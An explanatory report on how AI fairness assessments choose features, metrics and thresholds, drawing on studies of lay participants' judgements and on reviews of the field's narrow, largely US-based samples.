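# Lay participation in AI fairness assessment: how to study judgements across roles and cultures

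## What a fairness assessment decides and who decides it

A fairness assessment checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats people fairly. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use such systems to score or sort people, and a system that is accurate overall can still turn away far more women than men. Not every such difference is unfair, so the assessor makes three decisions to determine which ones are. The first is which features to check. A feature is a piece of information about a person, such as age or occupation, that the model uses or that is used to group people. The second is the fairness metric, a formula that measures how differently the system treats groups or similar individuals. The third is the fairness threshold, the largest deviation from the metric's ideal value that the assessor accepts as fair.

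Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, describe fairness assessment as deciding whom to protect, how to protect them and to what extent. AI experts, meaning people with training or professional experience in building AI, usually make all three decisions, but researchers have begun to ask other people to make them. The 26 people without AI training in Luo, Nakao and colleagues' study mostly chose more features and stricter thresholds than experts do.

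### Where the usual choices come from

The features mostly come from the law. A protected feature is one on which the law forbids discrimination, and the list varies by country and by field. In US credit law, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the US consumer finance regulator, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. In the German Credit dataset, a standard test set of 1,000 records with 20 features each, Luo and colleagues counted two features as legally protected: age and gender. Some researchers add whether the applicant is a foreign worker, because that can reveal race. An assessor who checks only these features leaves out job, savings and length of employment. Protected features also have to be divided into groups before anyone can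 measure them. Researchers using this dataset often split age at 25, which puts a 26-year-old and a 70-year-old in the same group.

Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 proposed fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit, offers over 70. AI experts tend to choose a metric that is popular, statistical and easy to compute, or the one their organisation used last time, and apply it to every feature. Nearly half of the studies that try to repair unfair models use only one metric.

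Some practitioners pick no fairness metric. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 people who work on AI. Three described explicit group or individual fairness metrics, while 11 used standard performance metrics as a stand-in. Twenty-six interviews cannot show how common this is across the profession, but they suggest that practitioners often choose a metric by default.

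### One lender, 200 applicants

Suppose a lender's model approves or refuses 200 loan applicants, half from group A and half from group B. An applicant is creditworthy if they would repay the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy | 60 | 40 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 48 | 32 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 8 | 12 |
| All approvals | 56 | 44 |

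Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for a creditworthy applicant and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when both groups have the same approval rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Here the rates are 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points. As a ratio, 44 divided by 56 is 0.79.

Equal opportunity is the same comparison among creditworthy people only:

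$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

The model approves 48 of 60 in A and 32 of 40 in B. The true positive rate is 80% in both, so the gap is zero.

Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and, on top of it, predictive equality, which is the matching condition for people who would not repay:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$

That share, the false positive rate, is 20% in both groups (8 of 40 in A and 12 of 60 in B), and equalized odds holds exactly.

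The outcome test turns the condition around. It starts from the people who got a loan and compares how many of them are creditworthy:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

In A that is 48 of 56, or 86%; in B it is 32 of 44, or 73%.

The model fails two of these metrics and passes the others perfectly. The approval rates seem to disadvantage B, but a critic could argue from the outcome test that the lender has been more lenient with B, since more of its loans to that group will go bad. Someone who judged fairness by accuracy alone would notice neither difference, because the model is right about 80 of the 100 applicants in each group.

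In practice, a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. That is enough to assess demographic parity and apply the outcome test, but equal opportunity and equalized odds also require somebody to estimate which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

### Metrics that look past the group average

Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates only among people who share a feature that the assessor regards as a legitimate ground for the decision, such as length of employment. A screen in Luo and colleagues' prototype shows how much this can matter. Of 200 test applicants, the model rated 124 of 145 men (86%) and 46 of 55 women (84%) as good credit. When the same people are grouped by length of employment, the gap disappears or reverses. Among those employed for more than four years, the figures are 93% for women and 91% for men. At one to four years, both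 are 80%. Among those unemployed or in work for under a year, they are 80% for women and 74% for men. Women trail overall because fewer of them have long employment records. The counts are too small to show much about the model (only 15 women are in the top band), but the example illustrates a general difficulty. If women have shorter records because employers treated them worse, conditioning on employment hides the unfairness it was meant to isolate. The assessor has to judge whether a feature is legitimate, because no formula can determine that.

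Two other metrics assess individuals. Counterfactual fairness holds when changing only a protected feature in an applicant's record, say from female to male, does not change the decision. Luo and colleagues score it as the share of applicants whose decision stays the same. (A more demanding version also changes whatever the protected feature would have caused, such as a career break. This requires a causal model.) Consistency holds when similar applicants get similar decisions. For each applicant, the assessor averages the decisions for the nearest neighbours in the data and measures how far the applicant's own decision is from that average. If four of an approved applicant's five neighbours were approved, the distance is 0.2. The score is one minus the average distance across all applicants. The result depends on how the assessor defines similarity, for which there is no agreed measure,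 and this is one reason AI experts more often assess groups.

### The threshold can reverse the verdict

A metric gives a number, and the number becomes a verdict only next to a threshold. Luo and colleagues describe expert practice as typically allowing deviations of 10% or 20%, or else a minimum ratio of 80% between approval rates. Applied to the lender, these conventions disagree:

| Metric | Group A | Group B | 20-point tolerance | 10-point tolerance | Ratio of at least 0.80 |
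|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 56% | 44% | pass | fail | fail (0.79) |
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% | pass | pass | pass (1.00) |
| Equalized odds | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | pass | pass | pass (1.00) |
| Outcome test | 86% | 73% | pass | fail | pass (0.85) |

A minimum ratio of 80% is stricter than a tolerance of 20 points, though the two are easy to confuse. Rates that meet the ratio cannot differ by more than 20 points, but rates within 20 points of each other can fail the ratio, as the lender's approval rates do. Against a 10-point tolerance, the ratio can be stricter or laxer. Approval rates of 6% and 4% differ by only two points but fail the ratio (0.67), while rates of 95% and 80% differ by 15 points but pass it (0.84).

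The 80% figure is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that comes from US guidelines on hiring tests, first issued in 1978, and not from credit law. Under these guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences may still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. That last exception could apply to the lender. One more approval in B would raise the ratio to 45/56, or 0.80, which is enough to pass. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more about one time in eleven, so the gap is not statistically significant by the usual standard. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, chance alone would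 almost never produce a gap that large.

The legal basis for the 80% threshold is also less firm than its frequent citation suggests. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the hiring guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The commission has since proposed to rescind them, according to *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026). Credit law has moved in the same direction. The CFPB rule, published in April 2026, provides that the credit statute does not authorise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral policy that harms one group more without a legitimate justification. Two organisations sued in October to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side.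 An assessor who says "the law requires 80%" should be able to specify which law and the date at which the claim held.

### Why no model satisfies every metric

The lender's trouble starts with the base rates, the shares of creditworthy people in each group: 60% in A and 40% in B. Approvals come partly from creditworthy applicants and partly from mistakes, so

$$\text{approval rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{base rate}$$

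where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 80% and 20% in both groups, the 20-point difference in base rates turns into a difference in approvals of 0.6 × 20, which is the 12 points in the table. As long as the error rates match and the base rates do not, the approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. A model like that approves good and bad applicants at the same rate and is useless.

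Suppose the lender tries anyway, and raises approvals in B from 44 to 56. The 12 extra approvals must come from the 56 people the model refused, only eight of whom are creditworthy, so at least four of the new loans go to people who will not repay. The false positive rate in B rises to at least 16 of 60, or about 27%, and equalized odds fails.

Equal error rates also produce unequal results on the outcome test, unless the base rates are equal or the model never approves anyone who would default. Among approved applicants, the odds of being creditworthy are TPR/FPR times the odds in the whole group. That gives 4 × 60/40, or 6 to 1, for A and 4 × 40/60, or about 2.7 to 1, for B. A model that predicted perfectly would approve 60 people in A and 40 in B, which would widen the demographic parity gap from 12 points to 20.

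Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind for systems that give each person a probability rather than a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 70% should belong to the positive class. The second is that people in the positive class should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people in the negative class should too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to scores that human officials assign.

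The proof grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant in the United States will be arrested again. Angwin and colleagues had argued that COMPAS was biased because it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the two sides were relying on different conditions, and that an imperfect tool could not have met both sides' conditions when base rates were unequal.

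Mathematics cannot determine which fairness condition should take priority, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) treats the trade-off as a difficult choice for stakeholders. For the lender, the choice depends partly on how bad it is to refuse someone who would have repaid, compared with lending to someone who will default. It also depends on where the base rates come from. Equal opportunity takes the counts of 60 and 40 creditworthy people as given, while demographic parity does not, so anyone who thinks B has fewer creditworthy members because of past discrimination has a reason to prefer demographic parity. Facts such as the sample size, the quality of the repayment records and the law in force also matter. An AI expert will usually know more about some of these, and can warn people about combinations of conditions that no model could meet. But that expertise gives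 them no special authority to decide whose losses should count for more, so it matters who makes the choice.

### Kinds of fairness and kinds of people

All of the metrics above measure outcome fairness, the fairness of a system's decisions. Procedural fairness concerns how the system reaches them, for instance whether it uses gender as an input. Interactional fairness concerns whether people understand what the system tells them and feel respected in dealing with it. A lender can do well on one and badly on another. It could delete group membership from the model and still approve 56 and 44, because other features carry much of the same information. It could also approve groups at equal rates but send refusal letters that nobody can understand. Assessments focus mostly on outcome fairness, largely because it is easier to quantify. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Empowering Affected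 Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* that procedural fairness has no standard metrics yet. The few existing checks mostly look for sensitive features among the inputs.

The people who might judge a system have different relationships to it. A decision subject is someone the system makes or informs a decision about, such as a loan applicant. A domain expert, such as a loan officer or social worker, works in the field where the organisation uses the system. A policymaker writes or enforces the rules the system has to meet. Policymakers already influence many assessments because they created the list of protected features and the four-fifths rule.

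A lay stakeholder is anyone with a stake in an AI system and no training or professional experience in building AI. *I think this is fair* uses the term only for people whom the system's decisions affect, and the study of affected individuals likewise treats regulators as a separate group, placing them with AI experts among those who already carry out assessments. This report uses the term more broadly, to include domain experts and policymakers who lack AI expertise. It therefore covers a loan officer who has never built a model, but not a data scientist at the regulator. One person can hold several roles, since loan officers also apply for mortgages. A study that compares roles therefore has to record which ones each participant holds and tell participants which one to judge from.

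## What lay people decided in recent studies, and who was not asked

Researchers studying lay people's views on fairness metrics have mostly asked which metric they prefer, usually from a short list and for features such as race. Luo and colleagues, from the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu, asked people to make all three decisions in a fairness assessment. They presented the study in April 2026 at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction.

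### Two hours with a credit model

The team recruited 30 people without AI training through social media and university channels and met each of them in person. Because the researchers could only recruit locally, they used purposive sampling, which selects participants for their variety or particular experience rather than at random, and looked for a range of nationalities and professions. The participants acted as potential decision subjects because any of them might one day apply for credit, and 14 had already applied for a loan.

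The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, on the German Credit dataset. They showed participants the model's ratings of 200 applicants, and 76% of these ratings were correct. Participants could open any applicant's record, compare the model's rating with the true one and see which features carried the most weight. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to judge a system as fairer when it favours them.

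A session took about 110 minutes and had three main tasks. Participants first spent about 20 minutes ticking the features they considered crucial for assessing fairness and dragging them into order of priority. They then spent about 55 minutes choosing metrics and thresholds for features. The software offered eight metrics, each with a plain-language explanation, its strengths and weaknesses, and its result for this model. Participants could also describe a metric of their own. They set each threshold as a percentage from 0% to 100%. In the last ten minutes, the researcher explained that metrics can conflict and invited participants to reorder their lists. Participants thought aloud throughout. The researcher answered questions about the tasks and the software but offered no opinions on fairness.

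The published results cover 26 of the 30 people, because the other four judged the model by a different idea of fairness. (The first preprint analysed all 30, so figures quoted from it may differ.)

### Which features they wanted to check

Participants chose 6.15 features each on average. One person chose a single feature and another chose eleven. Gender and foreign-worker status each got 21 votes and age got 20. These are also the three features that experts usually check in this dataset. But 15 people wanted to check whether the model treated applicants with a registered telephone number differently from those without one. Twelve chose the number of dependants and ten chose the purpose of the loan. The amount of credit was the only one of the 20 available features that nobody chose.

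Participants' reasons explain much of this pattern. Sixteen said that a feature they had picked had nothing to do with repaying a loan, and 12 objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels. One called the telephone feature "nonsense". Eight did not want the model to prejudge people's choices, such as what they wanted to borrow for. Participants were mostly looking for features that might sway the model but should not. The amount of credit did not fit this description because they considered it a proper ground for a decision. They were judging relevance more than legal status, which explains why 25 of the 26 chose both protected or sensitive features and other features.

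Still, 18 people put a feature from the law's list (gender, age or foreign-worker status) first. Ten participants changed their priorities during the session after working with the metrics, mostly by shifting one feature near the top.

### Which metrics they chose

The 26 participants selected about 160 features between them and gave a metric to 128, which Luo and colleagues count as 128 feature-metric pairs. Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 pairs), followed by custom metrics (28 pairs). Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics experts use most.

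One person could contribute eight pairs, so the totals can mislead. The researchers also published each participant's choices, which makes it possible to count people:

| Metric | Pairs | People who used it | Most pairs from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 | 13 | 4 |
| Custom metric | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 | 3 |
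| Consistency | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Predictive equality | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal opportunity was used for more pairs than conditional statistical parity, but by fewer people (six compared with ten). The two counts differ because two participants account for 14 of the 20 equal opportunity pairs. Counterfactual fairness was the most used by either count, and half of the participants used it at least once.

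Luo and colleagues report that 20 of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, and their explanations were often sensible. Several people applied counterfactual fairness to age or telephone because changing an irrelevant detail should not change the decision. For foreign workers, five people chose equalized odds because it covers both those who would repay and those who would not. Three used conditional statistical parity for dependants. One of them reasoned that a bank should also consider salary or savings when an applicant has a large family, so a fair comparison had to account for them.

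Most custom metrics combined metrics that participants had already been offered. A typical one, for dependants, required both counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity. Two participants paired equal opportunity with the true negative rate, which is the share of non-repayers whom the model refuses. If they meant to compare this rate between groups, their metric was equivalent to equalized odds, because groups with equal true negative rates also have equal false positive rates. Five pairs would then move from the custom row of the table to the equalized odds row.

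Luo and colleagues are confident that participants understood the metrics, because each person reasoned aloud and the researchers could follow the reasoning. Nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand, though. At least one mistakenly felt that achieving either consistency or counterfactual fairness would bring about the other. A model that ignores gender satisfies counterfactual fairness for gender but can still be inconsistent, approving one applicant and refusing another with an almost identical record if they fall on opposite sides of its cut-off.

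### How strict their thresholds were

For the most popular pairs with standard metrics, the average thresholds were low:

| Feature | Metric | Mean threshold | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 6.00% | 5 |
| Telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 4.75% | 6 |
| Dependants | Conditional statistical parity | 3.50% | 3 |
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds | 3.20% | 5 |

These are averages of very few answers. The 3.50% for dependants comes from two people who said 5% and one who said 0.5%. Answers for the telephone ranged from 0% to 10%. Elsewhere in the results, one participant accepted 40% for each of gender, foreign-worker status and the purpose of the loan.

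Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with the 10% or 20% that experts typically allow, and conclude that lay people are stricter. The comparison is loose. The 20% figure comes from the four-fifths rule, which concerns approval rates and so belongs to demographic parity, the only available metric that no participant used. For the 10% figure, the researchers cite a single 2021 paper on synthetic data. A 6% threshold on counterfactual fairness instead means that up to 12 of 200 applicants could get a different decision if their age group changed. The researchers acknowledge that thresholds may not be comparable across metrics.

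A person with a stricter threshold can reach a more lenient verdict if they use a different fairness metric. In the example of the lender with 200 applicants, someone who applies equalized odds with a tolerance of 3.2% will pass the model, because the error rates in groups A and B are identical. An expert who applies demographic parity with a tolerance of 10 points will fail it, because the approval rates differ by 12 points.

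A model can also fail a strict threshold by chance. In group B, 40 applicants are creditworthy, so one extra approval among them would open a gap of 2.5 points in the true positive rates, and two would open a gap of 5 points. Suppose a model has equal error rates in both groups, 80% and 20% as before. Tested on a fresh set of 200 applicants with the same make-up, it would exceed a 3.2% tolerance on equalized odds more than nine times in ten. Participants who want such a low threshold may be asking for something that only a much larger test set could confirm.

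### Eighteen people who wrote their own criteria

In another 2026 study, Luo and colleagues first asked 18 people, again without AI training, what fairness meant to them. They then explained the eight standard metrics as examples and helped each person turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. Where the software could not express an idea, the researchers programmed it on the spot. The study used the same dataset and type of model as before, and sessions took about 95 minutes.

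The 18 participants produced 47 criteria, between one and five each:

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing outcome metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

All but one of the participants built at least one criterion that went beyond a single existing metric. The largest group of criteria concerned procedural fairness, which the first study had not been designed to measure. Ten of these 18 criteria simply banned certain features from the model's training. The others set rules for how much each feature could count. In a logistic regression each feature has a weight, so one participant's idea of a fair model could be written as

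$$w_{\text{history}} \neq 0,\quad w_{\text{savings}} \neq 0,\quad w_{\text{gender}} = w_{\text{age}} = 0,\quad w_{\text{history}} > w_f \text{ for every other feature } f$$

These rules require the model to use credit history and savings, give no weight to gender or age, and rely most on credit history. The software scored a model against such a list by the share of rules it met, so a model that met three out of five got 60%. Rules like these are harder to check in complex models, which do not have one weight per feature. They also do not guarantee equal approval rates, as the lender's case showed.

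Three of the new outcome metrics used the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy people whom the model wrongly refuses, without comparing groups. The lender turns down 12 creditworthy applicants in A and 8 in B, which is 20 out of 100 creditworthy applicants. The lender satisfies equal opportunity because the rate is the same in both groups. A participant who cared about the false negative rate could still object that one creditworthy applicant in five is refused a loan.

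Demographic parity, which nobody chose in the first study, reappeared in three criteria that combined it with counterfactual fairness, written by two participants. Under one criterion, the model had to give the same decision if an applicant's gender changed and also approve men and women at equal rates. It is hard to meet both conditions when men's and women's records differ, because a model that ignores gender will then usually approve them at different rates. But the criterion makes it harder to claim that lay people reject demographic parity, since some of them may consider it necessary but not sufficient.

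The finding about strict thresholds did not clearly recur either. Most thresholds in the second study were between 0% and 20%, a range that includes both expert conventions. Two people rejected a single cut-off, and one of them preferred a scale on which meeting 80% or more of the conditions was fair and meeting 70% to 79% was partially fair.

The interest in features that the law does not protect did recur. Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, 13 applied it to unprotected features. One of these compared unskilled workers with everyone else. Thirteen people also drew their own boundaries between groups, including one who wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, which the usual split at 25 does not allow.

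Participants seem to have understood the fairness concepts well, scoring an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test after the session. They found the work mentally demanding but rated their overall workload as low.

### Who these 44 people were

In the second study, 13 people tried to imagine the biases that others might face, while five reasoned from their own disadvantages. One of the five, an immigrant who attributed a past rejection to being an immigrant, wanted to guard against bias by nationality or race. If personal history can lead people to a criterion, the criteria a study collects will depend on who takes part.

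| | First study (26 analysed) | Second study (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 18 | 10 |
| Over 50 | 1 | 0 |
| University degree | 25 | 14 |
| Work in computing or IT | 3 | 5 |
| Experience with loans | 11 | 12 |
| British | 3 | 5 |
| Chinese | 7 | 4 |
| Indian | 7 | 2 |

The participants had an unusually wide mix of nationalities for such small groups, but they were all within reach of one Scottish university, and most had degrees. No nationality had more than seven members in either study, and neither paper compares nationalities. If the Chinese and British participants in the first study had chosen differently, we could not tell whether nationality, age or something else explained the difference. Luo and colleagues defend using a young sample in their first study by pointing out that young adults apply for many loans. That is reasonable for loans, but it leaves only one participant over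 50, aged 76, to represent everyone who might fear discrimination for being old. The published details record who had applied for a loan, but not who had been refused one.

Four participants in the first study thought a fair model was one that accurately predicted whether an applicant could afford the loan. They therefore picked features that the model *should* use, such as the amount of credit, existing credits and the state of the checking account, and disregarded gender as irrelevant. Luo and colleagues left their answers out of the results, along with part of the answers of three others who wanted certain features removed from training. This was reasonable, because some participants ticked features the model should use while others ticked features it might discriminate by, and adding up their ticks would make no sense.

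The exclusion still affects how to read the results. The amount of credit was the only feature that none of the 26 chose, but the excluded participants did choose it. More importantly, the results describe people who accepted the researchers' definition of the task. In the first study, seven of the 30 participants said what they thought the model should take into account, and the researchers set these views aside. The second study allowed participants to include such views, and 12 of 18 wrote them into their criteria. An organisation that consulted only the first study could easily conclude that lay people care little about a model's inputs.

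The contrast with AI experts also needs care, because Luo and colleagues drew on published reviews and papers for expert practice and did not give experts the same task. Published practice reflects deadlines, legal requirements and the wish to compare results with earlier work. In a two-hour session with 20 boxes to tick and no model to repair, an expert might also tick six. The study therefore compares what lay people choose in a session with what experts do at work, and some of the difference may come from the setting. The researchers suggest bringing both groups together in future studies.

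Even so, a few dozen people are enough to show that lay stakeholders can make these decisions with help, that they often go beyond the law's list, and that they disagree with one another. They are too few to show how common any choice is. None of the 26 voted for demographic parity, but even if they had been a random sample, which they were not, that result would be compatible with about 11% of the population choosing it. The second study used the same city, dataset and type of model as the first, so it is weak evidence that the first study's results would hold elsewhere.

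Luo and colleagues expect decisions to become more complex once policymakers and domain experts take part, and think cultural and social norms may also shape those decisions. They call for larger and more diverse samples to examine how fairness assessment varies across roles and cultures. In the second paper, they also call for involving people from marginalised groups.

### A narrow field

These samples are ordinary for the field. Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 200 papers published up to July 2022 at CHI and at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The papers contained 283 studies. The median study had 34 participants, and the median interview study had 16. The search also covered trust in AI, so some of the papers go beyond fairness, such as work on translation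 apps and on wearable devices that assess the risk of falling.

Many papers give little information about who took part. Researchers reported participants' gender in 64.0% of the studies and age in 49.8%, but education in only 24.4% and race in 12.4%. The review used a lenient standard, counting a phrase such as "a majority of participants" as reporting. Race is not always a useful category, since its meaning varies between countries. The missing education data is a greater loss. Luo and colleagues reported education, so readers can see that nearly everyone in the first study had a degree, but they cannot check this for three-quarters of the studies in the review.

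Location was also often missing, and Van Berkel and colleagues could identify it for only 180 of the 283 studies. In 97 of these (53.9%), all participants were in the United States, though another passage in the paper gives 95. Germany followed with 11 studies and the United Kingdom with nine. Two studies had participants from South America and none had participants from Africa. Because the other studies' locations are unknown, the American share of all 283 could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

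The imbalance arises mainly because researchers recruit where they work. In three-quarters of the studies with a known location, the participants were in the same country as the first author. Online recruitment mostly did not change this. Using crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through websites, gave studies more participants (a median of 276) but not much more variety. About 75% of the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the main sites, were in the United States in 2020, and some researchers excluded everyone else to make sure that participants understood English. According to earlier research that the review cites, workers on the site are also younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

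*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) focused on fairness and found an even stronger geographic concentration. In the March 2021 preprint, 23 of the 39 studies took place in the United States, four covered several countries and five did not name one. The remaining seven came from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and China. The subject matter may explain part of this, since 11 of the 39 studies concerned criminal justice, often in connection with American tools such as COMPAS. The search may also have contributed, because it included only publications in English. Neither review can show how much research exists in other languages.

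### Why the concentration matters for fairness

Henrich and colleagues, who popularised the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) in 2010, found that most studies of human behaviour in leading journals relied on people from WEIRD societies, who were often outliers. Van Berkel and colleagues apply this critique to research on AI fairness. They suggest that WEIRD societies tend to differ from others in their judgements of fairness, so a narrow sample may be a bigger problem for this research than for a study of how people point at a target on a screen.

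One of their examples is work by Blake and colleagues on how fairness develops in seven societies. An aversion to getting less than others emerged at around the same time in all seven, but an aversion to getting more appeared in only three. Someone who had studied only those three might have taken both aversions for human nature. The experiment did not involve AI, so it gives researchers a reason to look for cultural differences in judgements of AI systems but does not show that they exist.

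The WEIRD label also hides differences within countries, as van Berkel and colleagues point out. For example, they cite research showing that Black Americans' mistrust of the medical system extends to medical AI. The first study by Luo and colleagues is also hard to classify as WEIRD or non-WEIRD. It recruited its participants in Britain, but 23 of the 26 had other nationalities. Counting nationalities would show this international range but not that almost everyone had been to university. Someone judging such a study needs to know where participants were recruited, their nationalities and their education.

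### Has coverage widened since?

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) provides the most recent count considered here, though an indirect one. It reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. The United States was the subject of 28.3%, Germany of 9.6%, Britain of 9.2%, China of 8.4%, Australia and Japan of 6.0% each, and India and South Korea of 5.6% each. Excluding the 13.5% with no country-specific data raises the American share to about a third, still well below the shares in the two older reviews.

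This is not evidence of a trend, because Biały and colleagues counted studies of attitudes to AI in general, including opinion polls, and searched Google Scholar and Crossref instead of two conferences. Their figures suggest that research on public attitudes to AI covers more countries than fairness research did up to 2022, but they cannot show whether fairness research has since caught up. Even in this broader field, most studies concern Western and northern countries, and only 10.4% of the publications compare several countries. In van Berkel and colleagues' review, 30 of 283 studies, or 10.6%, had participants from more than one country.

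Participants' roles are harder to count than their countries. Van Berkel and colleagues sorted participants into crowdworkers (86 studies), the general public (83), domain experts and stakeholders (82) and people who work on AI or human–computer interaction (31). The third category covers anyone chosen for professional expertise or close personal involvement, so a loan officer and a refused applicant could both belong to it. Policymakers have no separate category. Readers therefore cannot tell from the review how often researchers have consulted decision subjects, domain experts or policymakers, or whether anyone has asked all of them about the same system. Comparing one study of applicants with another of loan officers would not isolate the effect of role, because the systems, the questions and often the countries would differ too.

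## How a person's role can change the judgement

Suppose the lender with 200 applicants tells an applicant it has refused, one of its loan officers and a regulator that its model approved 56% of group A and 44% of group B. There are at least four reasons why they might disagree about whether this 12-point gap is unfair, and each leads to a prediction that a study could prove wrong.

### Four ways a role could matter

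A refused applicant has lost a loan. The loan officer may have a smaller stake, such as a bonus for good loans, and the regulator has none in any single loan. If personal stake matters, refused applicants should judge the model more harshly than approved applicants who have the same information. Researchers can test this by deciding at random who hears "approved" and who hears "refused". If both groups give the same ratings, the explanation is wrong. Comparing refused applicants from groups A and B allows a finer test. Both have equal reason to resent the model, but the gap favours A. If only the applicants from B object to the gap, people are defending their group's interest as well as their own.

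People in different roles also know different things about the field. The loan officer may know that applicants in B tend to have shorter credit histories, and may therefore expect the gap. The regulator may know whether other lenders have similar gaps. The applicant sees only two percentages, with no reason for the difference. If knowledge explains the disagreement, giving applicants the officer's information should bring their judgements closer together. Applicants who understand the explanation and still object disagree with the officer about what counts as a legitimate ground for refusal, which is a question of values.

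People also differ in whom they answer to. A regulator may have to defend a verdict in court and a loan officer may have to defend one to a manager, but the applicant answers to nobody. If accountability drives the judgement, accountable people should prefer standards they can cite, such as legally protected features or the four-fifths ratio, and should change their answers when the rules change. The US consumer finance regulator's rule of April 2026, which removed disparate-impact liability from credit law, offers a natural test. A federal official should worry less about the 12-point gap after the rule, and an applicant's opinion should stay the same. In a laboratory, researchers could tell half the participants that they will have to justify their threshold to a panel. If this doesn't change their judgements, accountability is a poor explanation.

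Finally, people in different roles see different cases. The same model can look lenient towards B, harsh towards A or harsh towards B:

| Who is looking | What they count | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer who follows up loans | Approved applicants who default | 8 of 56 (14%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Reviewer who re-examines refusals | Refused applicants who would have repaid | 12 of 44 (27%) | 8 of 56 (14%) |
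| Regulator with approval statistics | All applicants who got a loan | 56 of 100 (56%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The loan officer sees borrowers from B default almost twice as often as those from A. The reviewer would find more mistaken refusals in A, if they could tell who would have repaid. The applicant sees one decision, and perhaps those of a few friends. If they disagree because they see different cases, the disagreement should shrink once everyone looks at all 200 records. Researchers should also be able to make two loan officers disagree by giving one of them only the approved loans.

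These explanations overlap in practice. Much of what a loan officer believes about group B comes from watching approved loans, so experience may give them both real expertise and a skewed sample.

### Winners and losers

Personal stake has the best experimental evidence, because researchers can assign good and bad outcomes at random. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, analysed answers from 929 adults in Germany, a sample close to the population in age, gender and education. In four scenarios, participants learned that an AI system would divide tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots or kindergarten places between them and 40 other people. They entered their preferences in each scenario. The software then gave them the option they wanted in two scenarios, chosen at random, and an alternative in the other two.

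On a five-point scale, winning raised ratings of outcome fairness by 1.44 points (95% interval 1.36 to 1.52) and ratings of procedural fairness by 0.83 points (0.77 to 0.89). The first increase is not very surprising, because the questions concerned the outcome that participants had just received. The second is more revealing, because participants rated the procedure as fairer when they won even though they had no more evidence that it was fair.

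Participants got either no explanation of how the system worked, a short summary, or a technical description with a diagram of a neural network. The analysis found strong evidence that this made no difference overall to either kind of fairness rating. Explanations also did not soften the effect of losing, although Esch and colleagues had expected them to. They described how the system made decisions but not why a particular person had lost, so a refused applicant might still respond to a reason specific to their case.

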